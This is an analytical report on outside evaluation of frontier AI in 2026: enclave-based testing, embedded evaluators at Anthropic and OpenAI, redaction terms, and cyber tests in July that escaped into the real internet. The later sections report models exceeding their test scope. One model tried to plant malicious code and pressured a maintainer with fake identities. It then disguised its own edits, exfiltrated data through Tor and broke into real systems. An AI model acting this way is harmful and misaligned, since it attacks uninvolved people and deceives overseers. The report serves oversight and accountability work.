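This is largely METR's own account, although an outside security firm checked its findings about the March theft. METR also showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made small changes to the wording. It still deserves credit for publishing the account, because evaluators who ask companies for openness should be open about their own failures. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and made its credentials expire sooner.

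SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems.

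Hurel and colleagues rate credential compromise as only a medium danger when an evaluator can only query a model. That seems too low for a model that its developer has restricted because of its abilities. The harm from a stolen login depends on the model's abilities as well as the depth of access the login gives, but the matrix doesn't account for those abilities.

### Testing a model inside a secure enclave

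Companies could reduce these risks by bringing the evaluator's tests to the model and controlling what comes out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes doing this with confidential computing, a standard interface for studying the model and a controlled channel for releasing the results.

Confidential computing uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep data encrypted in memory so that even the company running the machine cannot read it. The computer's chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software in the enclave. A developer and an evaluator can both check this statement before sending anything secret.

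*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a test works. The parties agree on the test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. Both check its attestation. If their programs have to work closely together, they can first exchange mock versions of the model and the test. The developer then uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and the code for scoring them.

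Each party must approve the other's code before anything runs, which is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each party hide parts of its code while a separate tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to the agreed recipient. The parties then shut the enclave down.

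This procedure gives an evaluator private black-box access. The ICML design adds an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which would expose signals from inside the model without revealing its weights. A similar proposal from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, includes capturing activations, steering the model and tracing which of its specialised components handled a given input. With such an interface, an evaluator could repeat Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness without holding a copy of the model.

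The controlled exit limits what can leave because an evaluator who took away enough activations might be able to reconstruct part of the model. According to the paper's formal analysis, the design bounds the risk of extraction but does not rule it out. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system that divide trust differently among the parties, so a developer that rejects one might accept another.

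This is mediated access, like Apple's Endpoint Security framework on the Mac, so if researchers invent a method that needs a new signal, evaluators will have to wait for someone to add that signal.

### What developers and researchers have built so far

The ICML design paper describes the underlying technology as ready for production, but says that someone still has to build and test the interface for studying the model. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is less confident about the technology. It describes confidential computing as very difficult to use securely and says that mature software for linking attestation to the release of secrets is still lacking. Both views can be right if the chips work well but few people know how to build a safe system around them.

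The first trials were very small. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the trial used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and biology questions that were also public. It showed that a company and a government body could jointly approve each step of a test, but the test involved no secrets from either.

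A more recent prototype used a model much closer in size to the best commercial ones. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran interpretability software, which records a model's activations, on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 inside an enclave. The enclave made the work 33% to 38% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. They explain that an enclave normally slows a model by only about 5% to 7%. Most of the delay comes from encrypting messages between the main processor and the graphics chips, and the interpretability software forces the model into a mode that sends far more of these messages.

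That slower mode adds more delay than the enclave does. In one set of timings, a step that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the interpretability software running, and 2.168 seconds once the enclave was added. Most of this delay would occur wherever an evaluator ran the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could reduce it by slowing down only the parts of the model under study.

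In August 2026, Google announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. It had put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave on its own cloud service. AVERI tested the model with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in the local context. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the partners published their method but no scores.

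Evaluators wanted this kind of test because questions that a developer sees may end up in the training data of a later model, which would then score well without being any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets even less well than developers'. Google's pilot addressed that problem, but AVERI saw only the model's answers, so the pilot did not test the deeper access that Apollo wants.

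It also used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues nevertheless found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle. Most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordinating the people involved.

### What an evaluator still has to trust

An enclave changes whom the evaluator has to trust, but it does not remove the need for trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. Everyone also depends on the chip maker to keep its secret keys safe and to write sound low-level software, which outsiders cannot inspect. ANSSI adds that people handling very sensitive data have to consider the whole supply chain behind the hardware and software.

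In Google's pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model AVERI was testing. Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published version. Some of Gemini's code used Google's private functions, which the team found too difficult to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

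The technical report supports the conclusion that Google could probably have seen the test prompts only by abusing code or services that AVERI was unable to check fully. This is weaker than the claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". There is no sign that Google abused the code or services, and the technical report openly discloses the gaps in AVERI's checks. A future test could partly close these gaps by using another company's cloud and an independent verification service.

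An evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one that customers use. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors can be sure they are testing the correct weights. Attestation can confirm that the enclave holds a particular file, but someone still has to show that the company's public service runs that file. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are dealing with a model that passed. The paper describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud. For users to make that check, companies would presumably have to make their public services verifiable too, which is a much bigger change than setting up a room for evaluators.

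Keeping a model in an enclave might not have prevented METR's mistake in May. If only scores had left the enclave, METR would have had no sensitive transcripts to put in the wrong database. But an evaluator looking for deception needs to read what the model wrote, and even in Google's pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. Letting evaluators take away more material for study gives them more to protect.

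A filter that stops weights from leaking out of the enclave could also be used to suppress an embarrassing finding, and the evaluator may be unable to prove the finding without the data the filter held back. The party that rents the enclave can also switch it off at any time. Evaluators would therefore be wise to settle the rules for releasing results before the test begins, and to have someone other than the developer apply them.

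## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Evaluators and AI companies spent much of 2026 negotiating what outsiders could see and publish. In February and March, METR examined the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations. The companies took part voluntarily, so they were in a strong position to set the terms.

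### METR's pilot at four companies

The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the agents that AI companies use for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its best internal model and the raw chain of thought, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' defences.

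METR sent each company a private report, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote one public report about all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement, since some of METR's earlier reports had needed company approval.

The companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Each could leave without public notice until it had approved its confidential information for release, so a fifth company could have joined and dropped out after a bad result without the public knowing. METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note.

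METR openly said that it accepted this because it depends on good relations with the companies. It therefore contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Any careful author might leave out such claims, but METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which are probably what a customer or legislator would most want. A reader commenting on the report wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator".

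### Anthropic lets METR in

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access", a month after Dario Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. According to an article in Japanese by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This is more useful than similar parity with most other teams would be, because a risk-assessment team needs to see a lot.

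News reports gave different impressions of what METR could publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) told French readers that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both were right, because Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept a redaction right. Redaction could have the same effect as a veto if the company removed enough of the evidence.

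The old terms were much worse for evaluators. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to write under those terms, covering one part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they had worked only from the internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have redacted any of their text or blocked publication. Anthropic did neither. An evaluator may still soften a draft to avoid being blocked, although Jurkovic and colleagues said they had not changed any of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

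### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving

On 5 November METR published a much deeper study, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

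Most of this work came before the October announcement, so the study does not fully test the new arrangement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the important qualification that METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that are easy to score. METR was unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks ability in ordinary work.

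The main measurement was an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' benchmark scores. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

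METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

The published numbers make some acceleration likely, but they do not firmly establish a doubling. METR also drew on interviews and internal data, much of which is missing from the public version.

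### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, details of the bottlenecks in its research, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

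This reason has merit, because publishing the redacted details could speed up the industry just after Amodei had called for it to slow down. Suppose Anthropic has found that one stage of training delays all the others, and has worked out how to shorten it. If METR published that, every competitor would know which stage to work on. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

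METR could at least tell readers what kind of evidence they were missing. It was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended heavily on that material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than those in the pilot, where METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant. METR still acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

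That reliance is harder to accept because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the evidence were clear, little would be lost by relying on a competent evaluator's report. But when METR and Anthropic's own researchers are both unsure how to interpret the evidence, a third group might well interpret it differently, and no such group has access to it.

Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. The case for secrecy justifies this less well than it justifies the redactions, because METR could have looked at the figures without publishing them. An evaluator knows what a redaction hides, but METR never found out whether the share of computing power Anthropic gave to safety work matched its public statements.

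### The private and public versions of one report

The best argument for METR's access is that it let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which an outsider could not have done. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

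METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it made the speed-up seem further below the threshold than it was.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold that the company uses as an early warning of risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have redacted the private estimate, and readers would have had to take METR's word that the public wording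 was misleading.

### OpenAI's pledge and the dismissals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. Anthropic had just made its own commitment, and OpenAI was under pressure because its agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ten days later, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they would examine its safety cases, structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and check whether staff had followed the conditions in them. AI companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

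Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

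The three did not comment publicly at first. They later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to host embedded evaluators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's explanation and the researchers' worry could both be justified. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it information they shouldn't share, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was fair without knowing what the three shared, which may have been unrelated to the incidents that OpenAI had been slow to disclose.

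The law probably does not protect the researchers as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties. METR is a private third party even when the company invites it in, so an employee who talks to an embedded evaluator depends on the company's permission. After October, OpenAI's staff had good reason to want that permission in writing.

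### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations would evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and model alignment. Depending on the assignment, assessors would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code and training data.

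Apollo Research's assignment is the longest of those with a published duration. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo plans to publish one report on training and another on the remaining questions.

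METR's assignment covers a narrower subject but gives METR more freedom. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Within agreed limits, METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, using checkpoints and monitoring records from the run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. An earlier three-week assessment by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

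Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It will get the raw chain of thought of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is "not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a useful safeguard because outsiders would otherwise not know what the assessor had missed.

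Goodfire will use interpretability software to study the insides of OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, so Goodfire could make OpenAI's models safer without doing much to hold the company to account.

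### Redactions and attestations at OpenAI

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms give Apollo grounds to object if OpenAI tries to suppress an unfavourable finding. They would settle few disputes, though, because nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, and OpenAI could usually give that as its reason.

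Transluce faces a more severe restriction. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released models. But some of the most serious dangers could arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to sabotage its successor while still in internal use. It also argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem began much earlier in development. If Transluce finds a problem like these in the internal model, its public report will not include it. Apollo's second report is supposed to cover internal use, so OpenAI has not applied the same restriction to every evaluator.

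Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also complain to the committee if OpenAI's managers refuse access or demand too many redactions. The committee is independent of those managers, but it is part of OpenAI's structure, and nobody outside OpenAI can make it act.

Apollo also needs a formal confirmation from OpenAI, called an attestation, before it can publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the team ignored a warning during training, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the training logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

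The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a published error would be unfair to the company. But it gives OpenAI the most control where there are no written records. A decision to skip a safety step is quite likely to go unrecorded, because people often make such decisions in meetings. The right to report a refusal would put some pressure on OpenAI, but readers would probably find "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement" hard to interpret.

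### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can have substantive conversations with employees on a pre-approved list, but must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches them. Von Arx also said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

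OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors could ask to talk to people who were not on the list, and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. That may be true of some assignments, but it does not answer the complaint that Altman promised access like an employee's. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

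On the published terms, the critics are right that the evaluators do not have employee-like access. Transluce says outright that it lacks such access, and an Apollo evaluator, unlike an employee, needs OpenAI's involvement before a serious talk with most of the staff. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its pledge under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. It may still keep that promise, since it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

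### The terms side by side

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | METR studied research speed in its first deep assessment; Anthropic dropped one planned check | Each assessor has an agreed scope; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Who may speak to staff | METR interviewed about fifteen employees | Apollo may speak to a pre-approved list and must involve OpenAI before serious talks with others |
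| Who edits | METR writes; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Assessors write; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Who can end it | Anthropic hosts METR voluntarily | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its November assessment but used free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

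METR got broader access at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, but outsiders can in some ways judge OpenAI's restrictions more easily. Transluce published its terms before it started, including the restrictions that will weaken its report. The public did not learn that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power until METR published its assessment.

At both companies, whether the evaluator can stay depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come in, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. A company needs this power to keep out spies, but could also use it to exclude a particularly tenacious investigator.

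### Can the evaluators be independent?

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement fairly well, because it took no fee. Whether it meets the operational one is less clear, because it can do this work only if companies give it access. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

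Gyges (2026) makes the bluntest case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and his answer is no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant could not audit people he had lived with or been in a relationship with. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

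METR disclosed another conflict in November. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during that period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work, which was a sensible precaution. There will be more such cases, because AI companies want to hire the people who understand these models well enough to evaluate them. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

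METR's record is better than one would expect from Gyges's argument. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host could easily have endorsed the conclusion and ignored the survey's flaws.

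The November assessment is weaker evidence of independence. Its main finding, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, supported what Amodei had already been saying. METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold is better evidence, because METR told Anthropic something the company had not conceded.

Gyges makes a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank cannot make its supervisors leave or withdraw a subject from their examination, and Anthropic withdrew a subject from METR's examination shortly before Amodei's comparison or within weeks after it. METR has some influence because it can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot order the company to do anything.

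Money could create worse conflicts of interest as the work grows. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture makes money partly by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It would also be hard to regard a firm as independent if its client might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

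Nonprofits that refuse fees avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still need money for staff. METR's two and a half people spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. Covering every major developer continuously would take far more people, and it is not clear that donors would pay for them. A levy on all AI companies, with someone other than the companies choosing the evaluators, would weaken the link between payment and a favourable report, but it would probably require a law.

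### Access, evidence and secrecy

Even an honest evaluator with good access inside a company may learn little. Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR could see the results of Anthropic's staff survey, for example, but the survey was too small and crude to establish much, and more access would not have improved it. An evaluator in that position needs to be able to run a new survey or experiment, so METR's freedom to design its own tests at OpenAI may be worth more than access to additional documents.

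Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a similar point when Anthropic let METR in, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has been discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, so it has a stake in how people define a good evaluator. But nobody can repeat METR's November study without the data Anthropic redacted.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model that does well on the existing tests may only have learned to do well on tests. Researchers will have to debate the evidence before they can agree on standards, so more than a few evaluators need to see it.

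The companies answer that they cannot publish everything. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders also increase the risk of leaks, as the two security incidents at METR earlier in the year showed. Embedded evaluators are meant as a compromise, in which a few trusted people see the confidential information and tell everyone else what it implies.

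The compromise works for simple facts. If METR reports that Anthropic's private estimate was close to two, readers can reasonably believe it. The compromise works less well for judgments like the 80% figure, which another expert with the same evidence might put at 50%. Cotra's objection is strongest for these judgments. The companies could partly address it without publishing secrets by letting a second evaluator, independent of the first, examine the unredacted evidence and say whether it agrees.

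## The July 2026 outside tests that reached real systems

An embedded evaluator such as METR mainly endangers its host company, because it may leak what it learns there. An evaluator that runs a powerful model with lowered safeguards can also endanger people uninvolved in the test. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, both learned that models in their tests had attacked real people or organisations over the internet.

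Both evaluators were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network and find hidden data. OpenAI and Anthropic had let them test models without cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, while Irregular had left a connection open by mistake.

### The AI Security Institute's test

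AISI began its test on 25 July and ran it 122 times, using seven models. It wanted the models to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the simulated networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover what the models were allowed to do on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, which involved opening accounts with outside services and making attack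 code reachable from the internet.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI conceded that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than on any technical barrier.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the related runs within about an hour, but the models had already been misbehaving on and off for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

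### Irregular's test

In one exercise, Irregular asked a model to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's engineers chose a company name that they thought nobody used, but it matched the address of a little-known real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, models from several of its customers attacked the real site, and some reached a database. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into the site.

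Irregular describes its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue from a single scenario. That description fits the matching name but not everything Anthropic found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. It found three incidents in Irregular's test environment, each from a different scenario. In one of them, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to break into a security company. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

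The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that it is hard to spot a real attack among so many simulated ones. That difficulty applies to monitors that look for suspicious behaviour. A test that is supposed to be sealed should produce no outside traffic, so a simple check of where traffic was going could have detected the incidents.

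### What the evaluators and developers got wrong

AISI admitted it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods, although the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions critics who thought AISI should obviously have kept the models off the open internet. Four days before AISI's test began, OpenAI had announced that its models had broken into another company, which supports the critics' view. But AISI deserves credit for publishing some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done.

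Anthropic was partly responsible for the faults in Irregular's test. It told the model in the prompt that the model had no internet access, but neither company had checked whether this was true. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden data. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans to document each test's setup with its customers.

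Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to supply models without their usual filters. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. Removing the filters was reasonable for a test of the model itself, but the developers should first have made sure that the test environment was secure. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own systems, but acknowledged that this work had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

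AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but this is only partly reassuring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without those classifiers to invited organisations for defensive security work.

### How much the models themselves were at fault

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents at Irregular closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had arguably been reasonable to think that everything they reached was simulated. After more research, Anthropic (2026) changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they wrote.

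Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had attacked the website with the matching name, had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but perhaps not Mythos 5.

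These experiments also cast doubt on what Irregular and OpenAI said. Irregular wrote that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the website's security was so poor that most leading models could break into it. Poor security explains how the models got in, but not why some of them kept going. OpenAI wrote that its model had mistaken the website for part of the simulation, but did not describe any experiment to check this. Anthropic had said much the same about its own models before it looked more closely.

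AISI's limited access made its investigation harder. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, AISI could see only summaries of the models' reasoning, and warned that these might be less faithful than the original. Anthropic had the full text of the reasoning for the incidents at Irregular. The developers had let AISI run their models without filters, but had not let it read the raw chain of thought.

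Anthropic also tested newer models in simulations based on the incidents at Irregular. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's attack, the two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

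### OpenAI's own test and the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic's search, began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. This weakens the argument AI companies could make from these incidents for keeping dangerous tests in-house.

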